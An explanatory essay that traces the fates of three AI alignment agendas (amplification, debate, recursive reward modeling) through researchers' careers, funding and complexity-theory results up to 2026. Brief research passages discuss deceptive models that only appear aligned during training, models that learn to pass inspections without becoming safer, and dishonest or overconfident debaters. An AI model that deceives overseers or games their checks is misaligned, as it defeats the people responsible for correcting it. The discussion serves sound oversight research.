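# Do AI alignment research agendas last because of their merits or because of the people who pursue them?

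## Three alignment proposals from 2020 and three explanations of their fates

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is organised into research agendas, which are sustained programmes of work on one approach, backed by people and resources. Some agendas last a decade and others end within a few years, but those that last are not necessarily the ones that were right.

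We can check that assumption against three agendas that were prominent around 2020: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. All three appeared in 2018 papers, two from OpenAI and one from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Amplification stopped being a named research programme after its originator, Paul Christiano, turned to another problem. Geoffrey Irving took debate with him to each institution he joined. Plain reward modeling, the simplest part of the agenda that Jan Leike and his co-authors set out, became a standard step in training commercial AI systems. Possible explanations for these outcomes are the merits of the proposals, the careers of their proponents (the researchers who originated an agenda or are its main advocates), and the proposals' usefulness to companies with products to sell. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the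 proposals work.

### Supervising work that people cannot judge

A developer who trains a machine learning system needs a way to score its output. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that score can come from. For a game of Go, a short program can work out who won. For labelling photographs or driving, a person can demonstrate or judge the right behaviour. But for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, a single person can neither do the job nor tell whether a system has done it well. Developers could in principle wait for results, but evidence about the long-term health of a transit system, for example, takes about ten years to arrive. They could instead use a measurable substitute, such as users' satisfaction ratings, but a system that maximizes the ratings may manipulate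 users into giving high ones. Research on better ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks is usually called scalable oversight.

A city official with a hundred-page design for a new transit system might ask an AI model for the largest risks in building it. A capable model can answer in seconds, but the official has no practical way to grade the answer, because that would require reading the whole design and knowing something about tunnelling, municipal debt and passenger forecasts. All three proposals give the official AI help with the grading. They differ in the form of that help and in what the model learns from the result.

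### One document under three methods

Under iterated amplification, the official splits the question into subquestions, such as what the project will cost, which neighbourhoods the routes serve badly and what could delay construction. She passes each subquestion to a copy of the current model and combines the answers into her own. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the two working together. Developers then train X to give directly the answer that Amplifyᴴ(X) reached through subquestions. The official then repeats the process with the improved X.

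At first X answers at random, so the official works alone and X learns only the simple answers she can give without help. Those answers then help her with slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. As this repeats, the training target always stays a little ahead of the model. Nobody has to read the whole document, because the subquestions can get narrower until each depends on an isolated fact, such as the interest rate in the financing chapter. To save the official's time, developers also train a second model to predict how she splits questions and combines answers. Combining answers involves value judgments, such as how much disruption a cheaper line is worth, and developers hope X learns these along with the facts.

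The method's key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. The coordination can be very inefficient. Even if ten copies together perform only 10% better than one, training still pushes X towards better performance. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person, so their tests did not show whether people can break down messy real questions.

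Debate gives the official two models that argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which both models see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge, here the official, picks a winner. One model's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the first model says the largest risk is groundwater in the eastern tunnel, and the second says it is the financing. The second quotes the interest rate that the budget assumes. The first replies that a contract fixes that rate. The second then reveals a line showing that the contract covers only the first phase of construction. The official can decide the point after reading a few lines of the document. This only works if the debaters cannot forge the passages they reveal.

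The central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, training by self-play, in which a model repeatedly debates a copy of itself, should push both sides towards honest answers, and after training a user can take the answer without running a debate. The arguments can stay short because a debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, with each side choosing the point where its opponent is weakest. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same method can check the total of a budget. One model claims a total, its opponent says which half of the items contains the error, the first gives subtotals for that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single item that the judge can look up. For a budget of 4,096 items, this takes twelve rounds.

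Irving and colleagues support the optimism with a mathematical analogy. They replace the official with a judging procedure J that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a model may offer J one answer x to question q, the system can settle questions of the form ∃x J(q, x), or "is there an answer that J accepts?" These make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y), or "is there an answer that J accepts whatever the opponent says?" Every further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which researchers believe is much larger than NP. This is only an analogy because no real model plays perfectly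 and no real official is a polynomial-time algorithm.

Recursive reward modeling builds on a simpler method, reward modeling, in which people give feedback on a system's outputs and developers train a model to predict that feedback. The model's predictions then serve as the reward for training the system by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). This lets a person train a system to do things she could not do herself, provided that she can recognize good results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

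The official cannot recognize a good risk assessment of the transit plan, so developers first train helper agents on smaller jobs that she can judge, such as summarizing a chapter or checking a cost table. She then uses these helpers to grade complete risk assessments. Her grades train a new reward model, and that model trains an agent to write better assessments, which can help her judge something harder. The process is recursive, with agent Aₖ₋₁ helping a person evaluate agent Aₖ. The original paper gives a similar example, in which one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper while another helps the user review it. Leike and colleagues pointed out that the helpers have to cover every aspect of the task. If no helper looks at wheelchair access, for example, the agent may get it arbitrarily wrong without losing any reward. They also did not know whether small errors by early helpers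 would grow into large errors later.

These proposals overlap. Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they describe the two as approximately equivalent. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications of amplification would learn a reward function from the assisted person. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) links debate both to amplification and to "factored cognition", a proposal from the organization Ought in which people split a hard task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time. The proposals also had contributors in common. Christiano co-wrote the debate paper, and he and Leike had co-written the 2017 work on learning from human preferences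 that the DeepMind agenda built on.

### Hubinger's comparison of 2020

In May 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared proposals of this kind. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment. Five of the eleven entries are versions of amplification, two are versions of reward modeling and one is debate. The other three are reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation, "microscope AI" (people study what a model has learned instead of letting it act) and "STEM AI" (a model that works only on science, engineering and mathematics). Hubinger warns that the versions are his own and that the proposals' originators might not endorse them. He also had closer ties to amplification than to the other approaches. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*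 (2019) came out of research at OpenAI under the mentorship of Christiano, who also gave feedback on the comparison.

Hubinger asks four questions of every proposal. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if a model pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than one that only appears to during training. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

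None of the three families fully answers the inner alignment question by itself, so Hubinger pairs each with further techniques. Transparency tools let people examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Under intermittent oversight, a person helped by an earlier version of the model makes this inspection at intervals during training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines ordinary adversarial training as generating examples that make a model fail and then training on them. Relaxed adversarial training does not need a concrete failing example. Instead, the overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically, and developers train the model to lower that estimate. The danger is that the model gets better at passing the inspection without getting safer.

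Hubinger finds the outer alignment of imitation-based amplification comparatively easy to reason about. If training went perfectly, the model would behave like a person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. This imaginary tree is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Because it contains only people, developers can partly control it by choosing the people and instructing them. The corresponding tree for recursive reward modeling alternates people with models that maximize a learned reward, and Hubinger calls its alignment a very open question. He is similarly unsure about "narrow" reward modeling, the non-recursive kind confined to one domain. The outer alignment of debate depends on whether honest and helpful answers have the best chance of winning. They might not if, for instance, arguments with more parts are harder to defend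 even when they are true.

His verdicts on inner alignment depend on whether an overseer could catch a deceptive model. One promising check is whether the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the output's later effects. Amplification suits this check fairly well. Recursive reward modeling may reward plans that bring benefits over many steps, which would rule out the simplest form of the check. In narrow reward modeling, the person inspects the system without a model's help. Debate has its own difficulty because the second debater may have to argue for an answer it considers less likely, so developers need a rule that permits this kind of deception but forbids dangerous kinds. They would also need examples of caught deception to train on, and getting those seems to require making deceptive models first.

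Hubinger favours reward modeling as easier to train, because people only have to give feedback, not demonstrate the task. He expects amplification to be practical to train for work such as general decision-making, though probably not for fine motor control. Debate benefits from the strong record of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, but those games do not need a human judge. Once trained, an amplification system will fall short if some tasks need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. Narrow reward modeling produces only narrow systems, while the recursive version can arrive at ideas that no person would have had, which Hubinger also considers a danger.

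Debate has the best theoretical case on performance. Hubinger cites a proof in a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes and Christiano that debate with cross-examination, in which a debater may question an earlier version of its opponent, can settle any problem in NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. He puts recursive reward modeling at NP, but concedes that the difference may be very small in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

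Hubinger neither scores nor ranks the proposals, and most of his verdicts depend on what people or tools turn out to be able to do. Amplification had the most entries on his list and the clearest account of outer alignment, so its later decline can't be explained by the field having already judged it the weakest. If merit explains what happened afterwards, the evidence has to come mostly from theory and experiments after May 2020.

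### What it means for a proposal to survive

"Survive" can mean four things, and the differences matter a good deal for these cases. A name survives if researchers still put it in the titles of their papers, even if the content has changed. A funded programme survives if some organization still pays people to work on the approach and they still publish. People usually mean this institutional survival when they call an agenda alive. A technique survives if developers still use the procedure, for whatever purpose. An idea can survive under another name, as when people who have never described their work as amplification train models to help a person judge other models.

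Part of an agenda can easily survive without the rest. Reward modeling survived as a technique through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training AI models on people's preferences. But Leike and colleagues wanted reward modeling as a foundation for supervising tasks that people cannot judge unaided, and a company can use RLHF without ever building the recursive part, so it would be a mistake to count RLHF as a success for their whole agenda. Amplification presents the opposite problem. Its programme ended, but if recursive reward modeling is an instance of amplification, as Leike and colleagues held, then any later work on AI-assisted evaluation continues part of it. A critic could fairly reply that by this standard almost no agenda ever ends. The standard is informative only if one can say which part of the original mechanism the later work retains.

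### Merit, proponents and usefulness

The merit explanation is that agendas last because they work well for their intended purpose, which here is supervising work that people cannot judge. Researchers notice which approaches get results and which run into trouble, and they move to the more successful ones. The proponent explanation is that an agenda lasts when someone is committed to it, recruits for it and argues for its budget, so a mediocre agenda with a determined advocate can outlast a better one that has none. The usefulness explanation is that agendas last when they help a company build something it can sell, which may have little to do with tasks beyond human judgment.

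The researchers who made these proposals also cared about usefulness. Leike and colleagues list "economical" among their three requirements, so that nobody has an incentive to train unaligned agents instead, and they describe their research direction as "shovel-ready" for experiments. Irving and colleagues worry that developers will be less likely to use debate if it makes systems weaker. Two of Hubinger's four criteria concern competitiveness. A safety method must be practical enough to use before it can make anyone safer, so usefulness is to some extent part of merit. The two explanations still differ over which tasks matter, since a method may improve a chatbot whose answers people can check but fail on the transit plan.

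Each explanation leads one to expect something different when circumstances change.

| Explanation | A proponent leaves | A serious objection appears | A product needs the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | Other researchers continue a good agenda, at the old institution and elsewhere | Work shrinks unless someone finds an answer | Developers adopt it if it beats the alternatives, but its long-term fate depends on harder tasks |
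| Proponent | The programme closes at the old institution and reopens at the new one | The proponent repairs the agenda and carries on; without a proponent, work stops | Little changes for the research programme |
| Usefulness | Work continues as long as the product depends on it | Little changes if the objection concerns only future systems | Staff and money arrive, and the parts that the product does not need fall away |

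If an unpopular agenda has an unanswered objection, no product uses it, and it closes when its proponent leaves, all three explanations fit, so we learn very little about which is right. Objections that apply to every proposal are no more helpful. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment schemes implicitly depend on aligned helper systems, and that machine learning systems are exploitable by default. That may be a serious problem for amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, but because it applies to all three, it cannot explain why their fates differed. The strongest evidence for an agenda's merit would be its adoption by people who neither originated it nor worked under those who did, preferably with no product planned.

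The explanations can also act together. Success in a product brings in money, which a proponent can use to hire people for the more ambitious parts of the agenda. A persistent advocate can keep an agenda funded long enough to get a strong result, which then makes it easier to advocate. The explanations are hardest to separate when a proponent leaves because of an objection to the agenda. Christiano turned to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has, including things its supervisors cannot check. If he moved because he doubted amplification, the end of that programme is evidence about its merit, even though from the outside it looks as if the agenda ended because its proponent lost interest.

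## What happened to each proposal when its proponents changed jobs

Whether colleagues continue an agenda after its proponent resigns is a rough test of the three explanations. Christiano and Leike each changed employers twice between 2019 and 2026, and Irving three times. The table also covers Beth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's experiments on debates between people, and Ought, the organization that proposed factored cognition.

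| Date | Move | Work left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Irving leaves OpenAI for DeepMind | Barnes and Christiano continue the debate experiments until late 2020 |
| January 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI and founds the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical research | OpenAI divides up tasks in a project on summarizing books, but runs no programme under the name of amplification |
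| January 2021 | Leike leaves DeepMind for OpenAI | DeepMind keeps using reward models, and the recursive part goes with Leike |
| About 2020 to 2023 | Ought turns from factored cognition to Elicit, a research assistant | Its experiments with human participants end |
| 2022 to 2023 | Barnes builds a team at ARC that evaluates AI models, which becomes the separate organization METR | OpenAI's debate experiments do not resume |
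| December 2023 to April 2024 | Irving leaves DeepMind and starts at UK AISI | DeepMind publishes a large debate study in July 2024 |
| April 2024 | Christiano becomes head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | ARC continues its theoretical research |
| May 2024 | Leike leaves OpenAI for Anthropic | OpenAI dissolves the team he had co-led |
| May to June 2026 | Irving announces that he is leaving UK AISI and launches Resolution with colleagues | AISI's blog carries nothing on debate up to late October |

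### Amplification after Christiano

Christiano left OpenAI to concentrate on theory. ARC's first major report, in December 2021, was about eliciting latent knowledge, a problem he did not think amplification solved. Nobody at OpenAI took over amplification as a programme, but the company published a project on summarizing whole books in September 2021. A model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. People supervised each step by reading its shorter input texts, so they did not have to read the book.

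The project kept amplification's division of a large task into small ones. But the researchers trained the model on demonstrations and learned rewards, rather than repeatedly training it to imitate a person assisted by its predecessor. Christiano and Leike were co-authors, so the project provides little evidence of how far colleagues would have taken the idea on their own.

Leike joined OpenAI in the month Christiano left, and he went on to lead its alignment team. In August 2022 the team named recursive reward modeling as its main direction for AI-assisted evaluation. If agendas follow their proponents, this is what should happen when the proponent of one proposal replaces the proponent of another. But it should also happen if OpenAI's researchers agreed with Hubinger that reward modeling is easier to train, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

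Ought could have been a second organization to pursue amplification. The non-profit had tested factored cognition with human participants, but it then shifted to Elicit, a tool that searches scientific papers and summarizes their findings. Elicit became a separate company in September 2023. Ought's staff saw Elicit as a continuation of their earlier work, because they wanted AI systems to reach answers through small steps that people could inspect, and a literature review divides naturally into such steps.

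Ought dropped the experiment that mattered most to amplification, which tested whether people who each see a fragment can together answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Elicit could work without settling this, since a user who doubts a summary can check the paper. Ought's history therefore fits the usefulness explanation fairly well. Although Ought was a non-profit with a long-term interest in alignment, its product kept only the part of factored cognition that it needed.

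When Christiano moved to the US government in 2024, ARC continued the theoretical work he had begun there. In 2026, the founders of Resolution, a new organization launched by Irving and others, described ARC as scaling up. They also listed "heuristic arguments", ARC's attempt to work out what a model knows and how likely its rare behaviours are, among the areas they wanted to include. Christiano's agenda at ARC therefore outlived his departure, at an organization that existed to pursue it, while his agenda at OpenAI, which had many competing uses for its researchers, did not. The proponent explanation needs some adjustment, because an organization devoted to one agenda can apparently take over the proponent's role.

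### The recursive part of reward modeling

Plain reward modeling stayed in use after both of Leike's moves. DeepMind used it after 2021 to train Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, and OpenAI kept using it after 2024. The recursive part did less well. At OpenAI, Leike and colleagues trained models to critique other models' work so that human evaluators would notice more flaws. They applied this to summaries in 2022 and to computer code in a June 2024 paper, which listed Leike as an author although he had left a month earlier. Both projects implemented the first step of the recursion but not the longer chain of helpers.

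By then Leike had turned to training AI systems to do alignment research, which was already part of OpenAI's August 2022 plan. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, started a team called Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. The plan still needed scalable oversight, since a person may be unable to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good, but the purpose of that oversight was now to help train automated alignment researchers.

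Leike resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had come second to products at OpenAI. The company dissolved the Superalignment team, whose other leader had also left. Leike's complaint was about his employer, not recursive reward modeling, so his exit is poor evidence on the method's merit. It does suggest that even a large programme with a public promise of resources can end within days of losing its leaders.

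At Anthropic, Leike set out to lead work on scalable oversight and automated alignment research, and the company has since pursued both. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether language models can speed up research on scalable oversight. In a later paper, Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The later paper's introduction cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 proposal, so the work clearly builds on it, though the citation does not show who directed the work. Because the agents had safety benchmarks to aim for, their success leaves open the harder case that recursive reward modeling was meant to address, where people can't score the result.

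### Debate at OpenAI and DeepMind after Irving

At OpenAI, Irving led a group called the Reflection Team and, as he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, hired Barnes. In her experiments, people debated the answer to a physics problem before a human judge who did not know it. Irving says she quickly found and fixed one flaw in the rules after another, until she reached one she could not fix. This was the obfuscated argument, a long, false argument whose error neither debater can locate.

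Work on debate continued briefly at OpenAI after Irving left in 2019. Barnes and Christiano reported on their progress in early 2020 and described the obfuscated arguments problem that December. Christiano left the following month, and Barnes later turned to measuring what AI models can do, first at ARC and then at METR. By the time the experiments ended, the agenda had an unanswered objection, no associated product and a shrinking staff, so all three explanations fit. The people who continued the work after Irving left were a co-author of the original paper and a researcher Irving had recruited, so it does not count as independent adoption by the definition used here.

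Irving's departure from DeepMind in December 2023 is a better test. He had led its Scalable Alignment Team, which covered both general AI safety and the safety of language models, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. In *Why I joined AISI* (October 2024), he wrote that he moved to government because safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and technical work close to policy was even shorter of senior people than the rest of the field. He was also uncomfortable working in a company where safety research sped up AI progress as well. He said every existing technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, which includes debate but doesn't single it out.

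Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI*, the 2026 post that announced his departure from the institute, that he had thought of leaving DeepMind as setting technical safety research aside. Debate therefore lost its main proponent for a while, but DeepMind kept working on it. In July 2024 its researchers published a large study of debate with weaker models as judges, which Irving did not co-author, and the company's technical safety plan of April 2025 still included debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the theory of debate with Irving, also continued with it.

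This is the best evidence in Irving's career that debate can last without him. It also fits his advice to others. He told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers at AI companies tend to think nobody else would pursue their agenda, but that the company would probably make up some of the loss if they left, as DeepMind did. However, several of the people who continued the work had worked or published with Irving, so the case shows that his colleagues found the agenda worth continuing, which is weaker evidence than if strangers had chosen it.

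### Debate as a government programme

Irving joined UK AISI in April 2024 and worked on safety cases before returning to debate. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, and by his own estimate in *Reflections on AISI*, they made up about 80% of his technical advising at first. In March 2025 UK AISI named debate among the existing alignment methods it wanted researchers to improve, and in May its new Alignment Team published an agenda with debate as its first subject.

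The team's method was to write down the safety case that a developer would need and look for the parts nobody could yet supply. For debate, UK AISI listed four claims that would have to hold: training has taught the models to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers when models play it well, the models behave in use much as they did in training, and answers that are correct most of the time are enough for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) develops these claims for a slightly superhuman system that a company uses internally to automate AI research. The sketch treats this as a low-stakes setting, assuming that the surrounding computer security is good enough.

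The team knew that obfuscated arguments were a problem for the second claim, and was working on a new form of debate to deal with them. Its broader aim was to turn each gap into a problem that specialists could work on without first becoming alignment researchers. For example, a complexity theorist could work on the rules of the game while someone else studied how human judges make mistakes. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had.

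If this had fully worked, it would have deliberately led outside researchers to adopt debate independently. The money came from a fund that AISI launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropic donors. UK AISI's call for proposals placed debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund covered alignment research generally, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on debate. Some of the resulting work may also outlast debate. One reader of the agenda on the forum LessWrong did not expect debate to succeed but welcomed subproblems that would be useful anyway, and a reply on the team's behalf agreed that this was important.

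Within AISI, though, debate depended heavily on Irving, its original proponent. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) collects the team's six posts on debate, and Irving is an author of all six. Jacob Pfau, who also presented the approach in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, is an author of three.

The team's work had also begun to widen beyond debate while Irving was still there and before anyone had announced a departure. UK AISI's list of alignment papers has the new debate protocol in June 2025, followed by an October paper on ways to suppress unwanted traits that a model picks up in training and a December paper on whether models that grade themselves learn to cheat. By early 2026, Benjamin Hilton, the first author of the May agenda, was hiring for another UK AISI team, set up to study the risks of AI agents.

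### UK AISI after May 2026

In May 2026, Irving announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He stayed on as an adviser and invited senior researchers to apply for his old job. None of this suggests that he left because of doubts about debate.

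Irving's family circumstances can't explain why his colleagues also left. Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left to found Resolution with him, and more researchers from the Alignment Team joined them. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS. The colleagues who left may have been following Irving, or they may have wanted what a well-funded organization could offer, such as more computing power and a freer choice of problems. In either case, AISI lost a large part of the group that had made debate its first focus.

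It is harder to tell what has happened to debate at AISI since then. UK AISI published 19 blog posts between the start of June and 26 October 2026, mostly about evaluations, cyber capabilities and incidents with AI agents. None of their titles or summaries mentions debate or announces a new head of the Alignment Team. Robert Kirk is acting lead of an alignment red-teaming group, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, but that group is separate from the Alignment Team and tests companies' models for signs of misaligned behaviour.

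The lack of posts about debate on the blog is weak evidence that the work has stopped. The blog had none in 2025 either, when the programme was most active, because the team published its debate posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. Five months is also a short time to replace a research team. UK AISI has closed applications to the Alignment Project and says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants. Researchers who already hold grants from the first round could continue some debate work.

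Other organizations have meanwhile taken up parts of the debate agenda. Arcadia Alignment, a new research group, chose debate for the first output of its scalable oversight team. Arcadia's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* thanks outside mentors called Simon and Jacob. Jacob is almost certainly Pfau, since the post also appears among his own on LessWrong. Another of Pfau's posts reports on a project from the winter 2026 round of MATS that trained language models to debate mathematics problems. That project prompted a former competitive school debater to write *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, about what American debating rules could contribute. These places have more public activity around debate than AISI's blog does, but most of it is still linked to AISI's Alignment Team.

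### Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to alignment. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. They aim to find principled reasons to be confident that a model that behaves well where people can check it will also behave well where they can't. They want AI systems to do much of the research.

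Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The grant took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The base grant is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on success in hiring and on computing needs. Resolution had no results of its own to judge, so the decision must have rested on the founders, their earlier work and their plan. Resolution's launch post also lists the scientific reputations of Irving and Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, among the reasons to expect that the organization can attract good theorists.

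This supports the proponent explanation, but most of the money is for work other than debate. The launch post lists five broad areas. One is scalable oversight, which includes debate, amplification and "scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's proposal for AI that seeks understanding without pursuing goals of its own. The other four are learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of model "personas". Irving, debate's main proponent, presented it with his co-authors in 2018 as a proposal for training safe AI. Eight years later he has raised far more money than AISI's fund awarded in its first round, but debate is only one of the approaches he lists, and he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no single bet of theirs is all that likely to work.

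The founders argue that debate could be sound in theory and still fail if ordinary training never leads models to the honest style of play that the theory predicts. Learning theory might show when training does lead there, so on this view the portfolio supplies what debate lacks. This reason for the portfolio doesn't amount to a loss of faith in debate, but it does imply that debate can't succeed on its own merits alone, which is a more modest claim than the original paper's.

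Amplification is back on the list, but the post does not mention any staff for it, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that it faces the obfuscated arguments problem just as debate does. Whether it becomes a programme again may depend on recruitment. Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors a large say over their areas, including hiring, and the founders say the final portfolio will depend on who joins, so whatever its merits, an agenda will need someone willing to run it.

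Irving also told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do not pursue more of these agendas because their researchers have succeeded with experiments for decades and so do hardly any theory. The launch post adds that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. These are the opinions of people raising money for an alternative, and Brown-Cohen's theoretical work at DeepMind is at least one exception. But these opinions would help explain why Irving's group chose to stay independent when joining a company would have given it better access to models.

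### How separate the cases are

The three agendas are not three independent tests, because a small group of people worked on more than one of them. Christiano contributed to all three, and OpenAI lost a proponent of both amplification and debate when he left. In 2019 he and Irving co-wrote an early paper on training language models from human preferences, and Resolution's launch post credits Irving with an important early part in establishing RLHF at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Barnes worked on debate with Irving and then with Christiano, and later worked on something else at Christiano's new organization.

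The overlap also lets one agenda's success help another. Resolution's founders cite Irving's record on RLHF as a reason to trust an organization that will work on debate, among other things. If that record helped secure the grant, the commercial success of reward modeling has indirectly paid for research on related but less useful agendas. Comparing the agendas' funding would not reveal this.

Anthropic's staff work under one of debate's originators, Dario Amodei, who runs the company and was the third author of the 2018 paper. Irving never worked there. The company had a debate project by 2023, which *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* traces to the original proposal and to a newer agenda from New York University and Anthropic. Sam Bowman, who did not originate debate, calls that agenda a fork of a longer series of ideas in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*,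 and he credits Irving, Christiano, Amodei, Barnes and Hubinger among others. Only the researchers on the university side come close to meeting the strict definition of independent adoption.

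## Theoretical objections and which proposals received answers

Job histories can't show whether amplification lost its research programme because it was the weaker idea. If it was, theorists should have found faults in amplification that debate and recursive reward modeling don't share, or answers to objections that work for those two but not for amplification. Theorists first asked how hard a problem each proposal could solve under perfect conditions, and later what goes wrong when the models have limited computing power or know things people can't understand.

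### How hard a problem each proposal can settle

Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if the debaters are perfect. The proof takes only a few lines because textbooks already describe PSPACE in terms of alternating moves and replies. The judge sees only one of an enormous number of possible sequences of moves, but that is enough because a perfect player would have made better moves if there had been any.

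The halving method that checks a budget total can also check a billion-step computer simulation of the transit network. After thirty rounds, the debaters disagree about a single step, which the official can compute herself. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation contains no randomness. The debaters must also be able to work out the network's state at any step. The theorem keeps the judge's work small but does not limit how much computation the debaters need.

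A later result further reduces the judge's work. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs only O(log n) queries for any problem that debate can decide, where n is the size of the problem, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of queries. This could matter in practice because human time is expensive, but it doesn't help when the debaters cannot work out the answer.

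Hubinger used the same idealization to compare other proposals. He assumed a person who can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time and a model that is perfect at its training objective, and asked which problems the person could trust the model to answer. The table gives his July 2020 results for the three agendas, from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. HCH is the imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves. In the weak version, they exchange only messages short enough for a person to read. In the strong version, messages can also contain pointers to text of any length.

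| Proposal | Class | Problems in the class | What happened to the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, strong HCH | R | Everything that some program can decide, given unlimited time | Lost its programme |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those whose solutions take up to exponential time to check | Continued at several institutions |
| Amplification, weak HCH | EXP | Those that a program can solve in exponential time | Lost its programme |
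| Recursive reward modeling | EXP | As above | Developers built the first step |
| Debate without cross-examination | PSPACE | Those that a program can solve with polynomial memory | Continued at several institutions |

Amplification ranks highest, and it is the agenda that lost its programme. Plain reward modeling isn't on Hubinger's list, but Irving and colleagues place ordinary reinforcement learning at NP, since a person has to be able to check whatever the system produces. By this measure, reward modeling, which became a commercial standard, is weaker than everything in the table.

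The ranking is limited evidence against the merit explanation because it is an imperfect measure of merit. Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place in the table. Between May and July 2020, he moved recursive reward modeling from NP to PSPACE and then to EXP because he had found better proofs, although the method had not changed.

One reader objected more fundamentally that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time, then nobody can build a model that plays as well as the theorems require. Safety arguments that assume perfect play would then not apply to the models people actually train. Another reader defended the proofs as a sanity check, since a method with a proof under ideal conditions is a better starting point than one without. Both points seem right, because this kind of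 theory can rule out a proposal early but can't show that one will work with real debaters.

### An error that neither debater can find

Barnes's experiments tested what happens when human debaters play imperfectly. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that the first judges, whom they recruited online, were often inattentive. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but still needed the debate to find the answer.

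The flaws that the researchers fixed involved simpler tricks. Debaters dodged questions, so the researchers required each side to state definite claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Debaters also used a word in one sense early on and in another later, so the researchers introduced cross-examination. With an AI debater, the questions could go to a saved earlier copy of the model. These debaters were people, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the transcript answered instead.

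Counting wins rewarded overconfident debaters. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who puts it at 99.99% will look like a better forecaster than an honest one who says 98%, 98% of the time. The researchers therefore switched to scoring the debaters' stated probabilities with a rule that rewards accuracy.

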